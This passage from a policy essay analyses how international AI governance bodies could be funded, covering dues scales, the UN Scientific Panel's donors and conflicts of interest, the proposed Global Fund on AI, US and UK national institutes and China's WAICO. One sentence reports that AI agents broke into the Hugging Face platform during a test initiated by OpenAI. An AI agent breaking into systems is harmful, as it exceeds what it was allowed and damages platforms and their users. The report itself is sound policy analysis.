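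A compute key would please most of these countries and put more than 70 percent of the bill on the United States. Its supporters could compare it to tonnage, which is a fair measure of what a country gains from safe shipping. But data centres are a poorer measure of what a country gains from safe AI, because people elsewhere use them through cloud services. A hospital in Nairobi that runs an American model would add to the American bill. The compute key makes more sense as a charge on the countries where AI development creates the risk, which is a respectable principle but a different one from the principle Curl took from shipping.

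The peacekeeping rates are a milder version of the same idea. An AI body could use the regular scale and add a surcharge for the few states that host developers of the most advanced models. The surcharge would reflect their influence over the technology without making the body depend on one of them for most of its income.

Governments would also have to agree on how any compute key assigns compute to countries. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. China would therefore owe about $2.5 million if dues were based on who owns the compute, and twice as much if they were based on where it is located. The United States would pay heavily either way, since five American companies alone hold an estimated 71 percent of the world total.

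Some of the compute is also hidden. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the available figures for China as lower bounds because little information about its computing infrastructure is public. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. A government is unlikely to declare smuggled chips if doing so would raise its dues. The General Assembly requires "reliable, verifiable and comparable data" for its own scale, and estimates of compute don't yet meet that standard.

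The compute figures could improve if the new body inspected data centres. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that governments can monitor advanced AI because it relies on huge, visible infrastructure and a few chip suppliers. An agency that audited this infrastructure would collect the data it needed to calculate dues. Each inspection could then raise a member's dues, which would give governments a small additional reason to obstruct inspectors. At this budget, each percentage point of compute adds $500,000 a year to a member's dues, while the hardware in Colossus, the largest system that Pilz and colleagues found, cost about $7 billion.

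The ceiling matters more than the key. If the body limited the United States to 22 percent and divided the rest by compute, China's share would rise to almost 28 percent. If it limited China to 22 percent as well, the two would pay $11 million each and the other members $28 million together, which is very close to the result under the UN scale. The choice of key would then mainly affect how the other members divided their part, and a compute key would charge more to those with many data centres.

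Without a ceiling, a compute key would also make it hard to agree on votes. The United States would be unlikely to pay $36 million for one vote in 193. If votes were proportional to payments, it would control 72 percent of them, and the other members would have little reason to take part. Under the UN scale, proportional votes would give the United States and China 42 percent between them, so they would still need other members' votes.

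Even under the UN scale, equal votes let states that pay little approve spending that others mostly fund. The 129 members with the lowest rates make up two thirds of the UN but together pay less than 2 percent of its regular budget. In an AI body with the same rules, they could approve a $10 million expansion and contribute about $173,000 to it. This is probably the best argument for requiring the large payers' consent to budget increases.

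### The leaders' call of September 2026

Proposals for a new AI body gained unusual political support on 21 September 2026, when Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched a joint statement. Its 22 signatories were leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they ask companies to accept mandatory testing before deploying models, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. Their most ambitious request is for UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain capability thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according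 to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

The statement contains nothing about a budget, dues or donors, although several of its requests would be expensive. For example, the signatories want countries in all regions to have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation, which somebody would have to pay for in countries that have neither.

The leaders also don't say whether the institution would be part of the UN. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) describes it as a body under the UN framework, but the leaders only ask member states to build on existing international mechanisms. Whether it is a UN body affects funding, because the General Assembly could charge the cost of a UN body to all 193 members, whereas a separate treaty organization could bill only the states that joined. Hindustan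 Times adds that the statement isn't binding and creates no agency, so governments would have to negotiate the details.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, notes that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India are not among the signatories. Those six countries pay 57.9 percent of the UN's regular budget, compared with 17.9 percent for the 20 signatory countries. If the 20 founded a $50 million body by themselves and split its budget in proportion to their UN rates, Germany would pay $15.9 million, up from $2.8 million if every UN member paid. Applying the UN's ceiling would limit Germany's bill to $11 million but increase what the other 19 had to pay. Germany and Spain already donate to the UN Panel, so they may be willing to pay something, but universal dues also require the governments that have not signed.

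More may join, since the statement remains open for signature. Stanciuc also reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency.

### Recurring bills, slow treaties and political will

An obligation to pay dues does not guarantee payment. In the United States, Congress has to approve the money, and unpaid dues are a common problem at the UN. The amount is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* shows that Congress provided $1.54 billion for the 2024 fiscal year through its account for contributions to international organizations. An $11 million payment would be 0.7 percent of that, and the $36 million under a compute key would be 2.3 percent.

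Legislators are more likely to object to the loss of control. When the UN revised its scale, China's share of a $50 million budget would have risen from $7.6 million to $10 million, even though China had not decided to expand the work. Curl proposes linking dues to benefits, so that a state whose dues rise at least gains more in return. This could help with a research laboratory, where members can count the jobs and papers they receive, but it is less convincing for a safety body, whose main benefit is that certain accidents don't happen.

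Treaties are also slow. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organization in Berlin, criticized the leaders' call in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He said that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on undisturbed, and that the European Union and the United States could already enforce existing laws against them. Belfield supports an international agency but concedes that building the institutions he proposes "may take years or decades". Because AI is changing quickly, a body that starts work in ten years might be designed for the wrong problems.

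Curl raises a more serious difficulty for an enforcement body. He thinks political feasibility is probably a larger barrier than funding, and asks why a country would accept an international agency's authority if it could agree on standards with a few allies and restrict exports on its own. Even a fair funding formula wouldn't solve that problem. Belfield proposes letting countries import advanced AI chips only if the agency has certified their regulation of AI. That would give most governments a strong reason to join, and presumably to pay. It would do much less to persuade the United States, which already decides who may buy American chips and would have to put its own AI industry under the agency's scrutiny.

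These objections are much weaker against dues for a scientific panel, which doesn't inspect anyone or need a new treaty. The General Assembly created the UN Panel by resolution and could fund it properly from the regular budget. According to the Congressional Research Service, that budget was $3.6 billion in 2024, so even a $50 million panel would have added only 1.4 percent. States would pay under a scale they have already accepted, and no donor could end the Panel's work by withdrawing a gift. But the Assembly had this option in August 2025 and chose to rely on existing resources and voluntary gifts.

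## The view that a few willing governments should pay

One advantage of gifts over dues is that a government that wants a shared AI body can pay for it now, without waiting for 192 others. At the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told governments not to wait for a global structure that all 193 members accept (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). She pointed to groups of countries from different regions that had already advanced climate action and human rights in this way. Baerbock was talking about protecting children, but her argument applies equally well to budgets.

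The histories of the UN Panel and the Report show how much time universal agreement can take. Governments promised to create the UN Panel in September 2024, agreed on its terms in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. The writing then took about a month and a half, co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters on 1 July 2026, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. The Panel's first report appeared 21 months after the promise. Over the same period, the first and second editions of the Report, which needed only one government's money, came out.

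A few funders can also agree on more detail than a large group can. Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he recalls that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the Panel and adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency". The Panel's leaders had to work out its rules of procedure while its members were writing the report. A government that commissions a review alone can settle such rules at the start, but no other government can then object if it settles them badly.

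### What Britain pays and what it gets

The United Kingdom is the clearest example of a willing payer. It commissioned the International AI Safety Report and placed the secretariat inside UK AISI, which gives operational support, according to the Office of the Chair's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). More than 100 independent experts write the Report, and its advisory panel has nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations, including the European Union, the OECD and the UN. Other governments would probably trust the Report less if British officials had written it.

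The Report's second edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before an AI summit in India. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praised the practical approaches it describes, such as testing models and setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities. He also called for fair access to computing power and data, which matters more to India than to Britain. India could therefore use the Report and promote its own priorities alongside it, whether or not it had helped pay for it.

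Curl's figure of £100 million for UK AISI in 2024 doesn't reflect what Britain spends now. DSIT, the government's science and technology department, plans to give the institute £60 million a year (about $79 million at Curl's exchange rate) for research and development from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The figure for 2025/26 appears to be £66 million, so this would be a cut of about 9 percent before inflation. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* also reports this funding, as a four-year total of £240 million. The cost of the Report alone isn't public.

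A four-year plan lets the institute hire people and start long projects. The UN Panel's donors have made no comparable promise, as far as anyone outside the UN knows. But DSIT's figures are only plans, and a future British government could change them without asking any of the countries that rely on the Report.

Britain gets expertise in return, since UK AISI is part of DSIT. Running the secretariat also brings the institute's staff into contact with scientists the government doesn't employ. The diplomatic gain is harder to measure, but the Report gave a British minister, Kanishka Narayan, a reason to speak for a shared international effort just before India's summit. That gain may help Burnham if he tries to broker a global AI agreement through the G20.

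Funding testers doesn't guarantee a government early access to models. UK AISI can examine an unreleased model only if the developer cooperates, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Companies and governments abroad can therefore decide what Britain gets to test, however much it spends on testers.

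British spending on tests also helps the UN Panel in a way that a larger Panel budget could not, because the General Assembly told the Panel to synthesize existing research, so it depends on evidence that others produce. At the July briefing, Bengio said that filling the gaps in that evidence would take more investment in studies outside the leading AI companies. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that the Panel warns against safety assessments by developers, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them for its own claims about what AI can do. If more governments paid for tests and published the results, the Panel could rely less on the companies.

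The Network applies the British model to a group of countries. Its members can compare methods without negotiating a common budget or sending money abroad. But each country pays for its own institute, so the arrangement won't help those that can't afford one.

### How the UN Panel found its money

The UN Panel began with no budget of its own and, apart from support "within existing resources", had to rely on donations. The UN General Assembly also encouraged donors to pay the travel costs of representatives from developing countries. Donations may therefore determine both how often the Panel meets and which countries can afford to attend the Dialogue.

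The Assembly gave no long-term guarantee either. At its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, it may decide whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference, although the members' three-year terms run until early 2029. A donor that wants to make a five-year pledge therefore can't be sure what it would be paying for.

In February 2026 the UN was warning that it might run out of money in July, the month of the first Dialogue. That February, a South African journalist, Sherwin Bryce-Pease, read António Guterres the clause on existing resources and said, "As you and I both know, there are no resources." He asked how a system without money would support the Panel.

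In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres said he was sure of finding funds because the purpose was "of global interest". He also expected member states to pay their dues and to change the UN's financial rules. When a journalist asked why he thought the United States would pay, he said it wasn't a matter of confidence, because obligations must be met.

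Until the summer of 2026, the UN had to return unspent money to its members even if the money had never arrived because some of them hadn't paid their dues. Guterres, who had sought a change to this rule, described it at the July briefing as a Kafkaesque cycle. On 30 June the Assembly agreed that, for a trial period, the UN would return unspent funds only if it had the cash. The change makes it less likely that the UN will have to withdraw the staff who support the Panel, but it doesn't give the Panel a budget.

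Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund supplied the rest. With their help, the Panel held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online in about three months, and it published on time. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the Panel released its first thematic brief in September, less than three months after its first report. The brief examines how AI agents broke into the online platform Hugging Face that summer during a test initiated by OpenAI. This is good evidence that a few willing funders can get useful work done quickly.

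Oweke writes that UN bodies with mandates on AI compete for a shrinking pool of donations, fight over mandates, and lobby governments for terms that strengthen them at the expense of other UN bodies. The bodies that lend staff to the Panel may therefore be competing for the same donations. Oweke also says that governments didn't want to entrust the secretariat to the UN's digital technology office and preferred to draw on a group of UN bodies. That office now coordinates the secretariat and employs its two fundraising and logistics staff.

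The donors' position is also awkward because, according to Oweke, rich countries opposed any route for government influence during the negotiations. For that reason, they refused to give governments the limited channel that developing countries wanted for giving the Panel administrative guidance. No government has such a channel now, but three rich countries, Germany, Japan and Spain, have a relationship with the secretariat as donors, which most developing countries can't afford. The rule against government influence restricts formal powers but does little to limit the influence of money, though this doesn't mean that any of the three donors has tried to influence the Panel.

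### The critique from Umeå

Tucker and colleagues, of the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, published the most detailed criticism of these arrangements a week after the Panel's report. They think naming donors does little to control their influence. They object that the report omits the amounts and conditions of the donations, as well as any declarations of the members' own interests. They also find it awkward that a Panel which warns about the concentration of AI power depends on three high-income governments and a fund "rooted in technology-sector wealth".

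The critics say that none of this is evidence of capture, where a body serves the interests of those it oversees or those who pay it. They object that outsiders have to take the Panel's independence on trust. Their article discloses that one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and that its publisher, Tech Policy Press, has received grants from the Omidyar Network.

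The Panel does have some safeguards. Its members have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The three people who help with drafting answer to the Panel on content, although the United Nations University manages them administratively. The Assembly requires members to disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their terms, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures. Tucker and colleagues favour publishing them. They report that the European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database, while an IPCC committee reviews declarations in confidence.

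They propose that the Panel publish the amount and conditions of every gift. They would replace earmarked national donations with pooled contributions, which go into one account, or ring-fenced ones, which the UN sets aside for the Panel's use. No government could then link its payment to a particular output. They also propose a separate committee to handle conflicts of interest and a firewall between the scientific work and the secretariat.

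Publishing the amounts would take little effort, and the Assembly has already asked for transparency, so it's hard to see a good reason for further delay. Nobody outside the UN can tell whether donors now attach their gifts to particular activities. If donors do, pooling the gifts would also help, because it would prevent a donor from paying for a brief on one subject and refusing to pay for another.

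Pooling has limits. A donor that provides 60 percent of the pool can still threaten to leave, and the secretariat will know how much funding it would lose. Curl's suggestions of a minimum number of donors and a cap on each one's share deal with that problem more directly. Pooling also doesn't work for gifts in kind, such as a building in Madrid. And it could reduce the total. A government that hosts a meeting gets some credit for it, which may be part of the reason it gives, and an anonymous share of a general fund is worth less to its ministers.

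Neither the UN nor the Panel seems to have answered the Umeå critique publicly. The UN's FAQ on the Panel, which predates the critique, says that disclosure by members helps ensure impartiality, but it doesn't discuss funding.

The UN did respond to a different complaint. Ahmed (2026) reported in September, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. He found that the Panel has close ties to donors who also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology it assesses.

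The Omidyar Network, one of the Panel's four donors, announced in 2024 that it had bought shares in Anthropic, according to a disclosure by The Guardian quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organization. The disclosure didn't give the size of the investment. Ressa said at the July briefing that the Panel's report has a box on Mythos, an Anthropic model. This conflict of interest doesn't show that the donor changed the report, but a large enough holding could give it a financial interest in the Panel's conclusions. Readers should know how large the holding is and whether the donor still has it.

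If willing governments are to pay because that is faster, they should probably pay enough to make such gifts unnecessary. If the Panel cost as much as the IPCC, Germany, Japan and Spain could fund it for a little over $3 million each a year.

### The Global Fund on AI

The UN is also asking willing donors for a much larger sum, to help poorer countries use and develop AI. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by the Secretary-General, proposes a Global Fund for AI with an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion. In February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion in *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*. He said this was less than one percent of the annual revenue of a single technology company.

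The fund would start with countries that the UN report calls "AI nascent". They have unreliable electricity and internet, little expertise and few usable datasets, and most lack a national AI strategy. The fund would aim to bring a group of these countries to the next stage within two to four years. They would then have basic computing facilities in universities or government institutions and could try out AI in health, education and farming. If the fund split its money evenly among the 92 states that the UN classes as least developed, landlocked developing or small island countries, each would get $11 million to $33 million.

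The UN argues that the fund is needed because nobody else will pay. In the least prepared countries, returns are too low for private investors to accept the risk. Governments and companies have announced other large programmes, including a $60 billion fund for Africa, but according to the UN report, several announcements don't specify where the money will come from. Even if the African fund reached all 54 African countries, 48 vulnerable states in other regions might still get nothing from the recent announcements. A few willing funders can choose whom to help, and they will leave some countries out.

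The UN Panel's report is a public good, but most of what this fund would buy is not, since a computer bought for a university in Chad isn't available to one in Laos. Donors would gain only indirectly, for example if more countries could detect dangerous uses of AI or take an informed part in negotiations on standards. Guterres adds that companies that build AI would gain from its wider use. A finance ministry may find these benefits too distant to justify paying several hundred million dollars.

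Compulsory dues would hardly be easier to agree on. Under the UN scale, the United States would pay $660 million of a $3 billion total, and Germany would pay about $170 million. That may be why governments asked the UN only for voluntary funding options when they adopted the Global Digital Compact.

The proposed fund would pool its contributions, much as Tucker and colleagues recommend for the Panel. Donors would sit on a steering committee with UN bodies and representatives of recipient countries. Independent panels would assess proposals, and the fund would publish its contributions and decisions. Governments and foundations would provide the core funding, and the UN report suggests several additional sources.

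Large technology platforms, for instance, could donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. Raising $1 billion a year at those rates would require $2 trillion to $10 trillion of qualifying transactions. The report cites the health organization Unitaid as a precedent, because a charge on airline tickets has raised more than $2.5 billion for it since 2006. That is about $130 million a year, and at that pace the AI fund would take more than two decades to reach $3 billion. The precedent is also imperfect because passengers pay the charge with their tickets, while a company could stop donating to the AI fund.

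Bonds are more promising. Donor governments have made legally binding pledges to the vaccine alliance Gavi that run for 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells investors bonds backed by these pledges, so Gavi gets the cash immediately and the donors' later payments go to the bondholders. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the first five years. The idea could be useful beyond the Global Fund, because each government joins by choice but can't easily leave after an election. The UN Panel is too small to need bonds, but a binding five-year pledge would give it the same protection.

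The AI fund has a target but so far no public list of pledges. Donmez reports that Baerbock said in July 2026 that the UN would not set up the fund before the Assembly's next session began in September, and that it was too early to discuss figures. AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1.2b* (2026) reports a pledge of US$1 billion to improve access to AI (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars), equal to a third of what Guterres wants to raise worldwide.

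The Gates pledge supports the case for willing funders, since its money may reach people before the UN has chosen a steering committee. But if donors prefer their own programmes, the UN loses money that, under its design, recipient countries would help to allocate. A foundation can consult those countries, but it makes the final decision itself.

Some critics doubt that more money for capacity would give poorer countries much control, whoever provides it. *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that a country can build its own data centres through its own firms and still depend on Nvidia chips, American cloud services and OpenAI models. This is a fair objection to grants that mostly pay for foreign products, but it applies less to training officials and researchers, who could also test the models their country imports.

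Voluntary funding can reach the necessary scale when donors believe in the cause. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which the UN report treats as a model, has disbursed more than $65 billion in over 100 countries since 2002. It releases money as countries meet agreed targets, so donors can see results. Results would be harder to show with an AI fund, because a clinic can count the patients it treats, while a ministry that has learned to assess AI models may have little to show donors for years.

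## The view that governments should fund only bodies they can steer

The United States could easily afford to fund the UN Panel, but its government objects to the Panel on principle. Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that the American diplomat Lauren Lovelace told the General Assembly in February 2026 that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes may influence. She offered American support to "like-minded nations" instead. On this view, governments should spend public money on their own institutes, on work with allies, and on international bodies in which they have a real say.

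Supporters of this view start from the idea that AI is a source of national power. In the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, the American representative said the most advanced technologies will decide economic and strategic competition this century. She wanted the UN to stick to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. If she is right about AI, a shared body to oversee it is much riskier than a shared public good like a lighthouse. A hostile government could use its seat to slow a competitor down or learn how that competitor tests its models, and taxpayers would help pay for it.

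The other argument for this view is accountability. Legislators can question the head of a national institute, inspect its accounts and cut its budget, and voters can remove the minister in charge. Both have much less power over an official at an international body.

*Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, adds doubts about the UN in particular. It argues that bodies that work by consensus can't keep up with a fast-moving technology, and that the UN can't enforce its decisions. It also asks whether the UN wants the best possible research on AI governance or wants to spread the benefits of AI in line with its development goals. A donor that cares about the research could end up paying for the development work. China's representative gave this worry some support in February by urging the Panel to treat capacity-building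 as a "core issue".

The Panel as it stands gives less reason to fear control by rivals. No country may have more than two of the 40 members. China has two (Song Haitao and Wang Jian), and so does the United States (Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer). Ukraine objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, saying he has close links with Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. But one member with such links couldn't dictate a report to the other 39. The three governments that donate to the Panel are also all American allies. Fear of rival control would be a much stronger argument against a body that inspected laboratories or licensed models, and American officials may want to stop the UN from moving towards one.

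### The American record

The Trump administration first applied this thinking at home. The United States had set up an AI Safety Institute after the first international AI safety summit in 2023 to develop tests that companies could use before releasing their systems. In June 2025 the administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that national security had served as a cover for censorship and regulation, according to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*.

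CAISI still tests models, under voluntary agreements with developers. It concentrates on risks to national security, compares American systems with those of "adversary" countries, and studies the dangers of adopting foreign AI. The US government kept the institute but changed its purpose within months. A shared body couldn't have changed course so quickly on one government's orders. Supporters of national control see that speed as an advantage, but a country that relied on the old institute's work would have reason to see it as a danger.

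The United States allowed the UN Panel to be created in August 2025. India's ambassador to the UN, Parvathaneni (2026), recalls in *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel* that the Assembly adopted the Panel's terms of reference by consensus. That means no government asked for a vote, though some may have disliked the text.

On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them in the UN system (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). The White House said in *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) that these bodies operate against American interests, security, prosperity or sovereignty. According to a summary by the American Society of International Law, Secretary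 of State Marco Rubio also described them as redundant, mismanaged, ineffective or committed to agendas that conflict with American interests.

Some of the bodies on the list probably seemed not worth the money. Fear of rivals can't explain the whole list, because it includes the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, which a hostile power is unlikely to use.

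The list doesn't include the UN Panel, but it does include the IPCC, on which the Panel is modelled, and the United Nations University, which helps the Panel with drafting. For UN bodies, Trump's order ends American participation or funding only "to the extent permitted by law", so it does not by itself end the country's duty to pay UN dues. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) calls the symbolic damage obvious but the practical effect harder to measure, because the administration had already begun to disengage from some of these bodies. Trump's review continues, and he could still add the Panel.

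Five weeks after the order, the Secretary-General's 40 nominees for the Panel came before the General Assembly, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members didn't vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Lovelace also criticized the selection as "nontransparent". António Guterres replied that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates.

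The administration still supports some of the UN's work. At the same meeting, the Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the unit that inspects how UN agencies manage themselves. In a committee on disarmament, the United States joined a consensus on cyber security and recognized the value of a new UN mechanism for it. However, the United States' *Explanation of vote* states that the mechanism must not add "any new exorbitant costs". Both decisions fit the view that a government should support work it finds useful and monitor what that work costs.

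The United States cooperates with like-minded countries through Pax Silica, an initiative to protect the supply chains behind AI. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (November 2026) reported that the United States had signed a declaration on security with nine partners: the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. They promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive technology and to protect ports, power and computer networks.

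Most of these partners don't think they have to choose between Pax Silica and the UN. Japan helps fund the Panel, and Australia, Israel and South Korea joined a European Union statement welcoming the Panel's appointment. Pax Silica also doesn't produce anything like the Panel's report.

### Britain's access to American models

Events in September 2026 showed how much UK AISI's access to unreleased models depends on Washington. That month, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until American authorities judged them secure, according to a later Bloomberg story on NDTV Profit. Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* describes the instruction as a request not to share unreleased models with UK AISI.

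In June, the US government placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company had to restrict foreign access to them, according to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*. After that, any developer would have found even a request from Washington hard to refuse. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had not given UK AISI the latest version of Mythos and had not explained why.

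On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister who had lobbied for the change, confirmed the next day that UK AISI would keep its early access. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers had talked to technology executives. When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how permanent any outcome was, but he was very confident that Britain could test the latest models.

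Bloomberg calls UK AISI the best-funded government agency of its kind, but its budget did nothing to prevent or end the dispute. Lobbying an ally did help. Britain could make early testing a legal condition of selling a model in the country, and some British politicians want stricter rules for American developers. But a company that received contradictory orders from London and Washington would probably obey Washington, which controls its exports.

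A UN testing body would hardly have done better, because it would need models from the same companies, and the US government would be even less willing to let those companies share them with an organization in which China and Russia have a vote. The dispute therefore doesn't favour universal funding over national funding, but it does show that "fund only what you can steer" works much better for the United States than for any other country except perhaps China, since most governments can steer their testers but have no power over the developers.

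### China's version

China has pursued influence by founding an organization. For a year after Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO, no other country publicly announced that it would join. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that 29 countries then signed on a single day, including 12 Asian and 10 African countries. The other seven were Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela and Nicaragua. Qianlong, a Beijing news site, reported that eight more followed at the end of the month: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. None of these 37 countries signed the Pax Silica declaration in November.

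The Chinese government hosts the organization and is the depositary of the agreement, which means it holds the official text and records who has joined. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the "Global South", a loose term for developing countries. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, describes it in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) as a step towards making AI an international public good. Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023. In November, the Chinese foreign ministry said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and on building skills and capacity in the Global South, according to the Chinese business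 outlet Yicai.

Other members have their own plans for it. Russian Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko told the news agency Interfax that membership would help promote Russian technology in foreign markets. Belarus expects to help shape the international agenda and take part in joint projects.

How far China will be able to steer WAICO is still unclear. Each member has one vote, so the others could outvote China, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* explains that the secretariat carries out the council's decisions. Under these rules, WAICO looks more like the universal model than a Chinese agency. But nothing caps a single donor's share, and China has by far the largest economy of any founder. If it pays most of the costs and supplies the building and many of the staff, other members may hesitate to overrule it.

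WAICO has no public budget, and the best-known promise of support comes from China. At the Shanghai conference that launched WAICO, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. He also promised cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union and ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. If all the training places went to the other 37 founders, each would get about 27 a year. That would help a small ministry but wouldn't transform a country's ability to test advanced models. The training is also a gift from China, which gets the credit, and nobody has said whether it will count towards WAICO's income.

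A contributor to *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance*, a collection of comments from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, considers China's bid for leadership "more aspirational than impactful" for now. But the contributor thinks Europe would be unwise to ignore it, since Serbia, a European state outside the Russian orbit, has already joined the organization.

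### Incentives at home

Even ministers who don't fear a rival have reasons to prefer bodies they control, and one is political credit. When Narayan announced the restored access, he talked about making Britain very hard to attack with AI, and he could mention that two government pilots had found more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in official systems. A minister who had spent the same money on a shared test suite could only say that officials in 193 countries now had better information. People who benefit abroad don't vote in British elections, and British voters may never learn that they benefited too.

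Donors to shared bodies look for credit too. After the February vote, Spain's representative offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting and quoted his own prime minister in the same speech.

By the time a new international agency shows results, the minister who agreed to pay for it will probably have left the job, whereas a national institute can publish a test within months. Legislators who vote on spending every year or every few years also like commitments they can reverse. A new majority can change the instructions of an agency such as CAISI, but changing those of an organization with 192 other members requires agreement from other governments.

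Earmarked gifts are a compromise between a national project and an unrestricted gift to a shared body. Suppose a government has $10 million for AI testing and cares mostly about cyberattacks. It values each dollar of cyber tests at $2 and each dollar of other testing at 50 cents. A shared body would spend 30 percent of an unrestricted gift on cyber tests. The government would get $6 million of value from those tests and $3.5 million from the rest. The total of $9.5 million is less than the gift, so the government won't make it.

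If it earmarks the whole gift for cyber tests, the value rises to $20 million. Even if extra reporting to the donor uses up $1 million, $18 million remains. A gift that had looked like a bad bargain is now a very good one. (The gain is smaller if the body responds by moving its own money out of cyber tests.)

In this example, the government would give core funding if it expected the body to spend more than a third of the money on cyber tests. A donor's choice may therefore depend less on its generosity than on how closely it expects the body's priorities to match its own. A government that believes rivals will set those priorities will earmark its gift or keep the money at home. If it trusts the other members, it can give core funding and avoid the paperwork of earmarking.

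The same reasoning explains why donors don't do everything at home. A national institute could run the cyber tests and would answer only to its own government, but other countries might distrust the results. A donor that earmarks a gift to a shared body gets the tests it wants and some of that body's credibility. That credibility will suffer if individual donors come to decide most of the body's work.

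### The price of staying out

The United States loses very little information by refusing to support the UN Panel, because anyone can download the Panel's reports, but it does lose some influence. When the Assembly appointed the Panel, Britain's representative asked the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those rules. China's representative asked for more attention to capacity-building. The American representative instead argued that the Panel shouldn't exist in that form, which made it harder for the United States to press for the clearer procedures that might have met its own complaint about transparency.

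This loss is modest, since the Panel's members have promised to take no instructions from governments. It would be greater with a body whose decisions others have to follow, because a government that avoids organizations it can't steer may still have to live with their rules. If WAICO's members adopted a common format for safety tests, American companies that wanted to sell AI to governments in Brazil, Indonesia or South Africa might have to use it, even though the United States would have had no vote on it.

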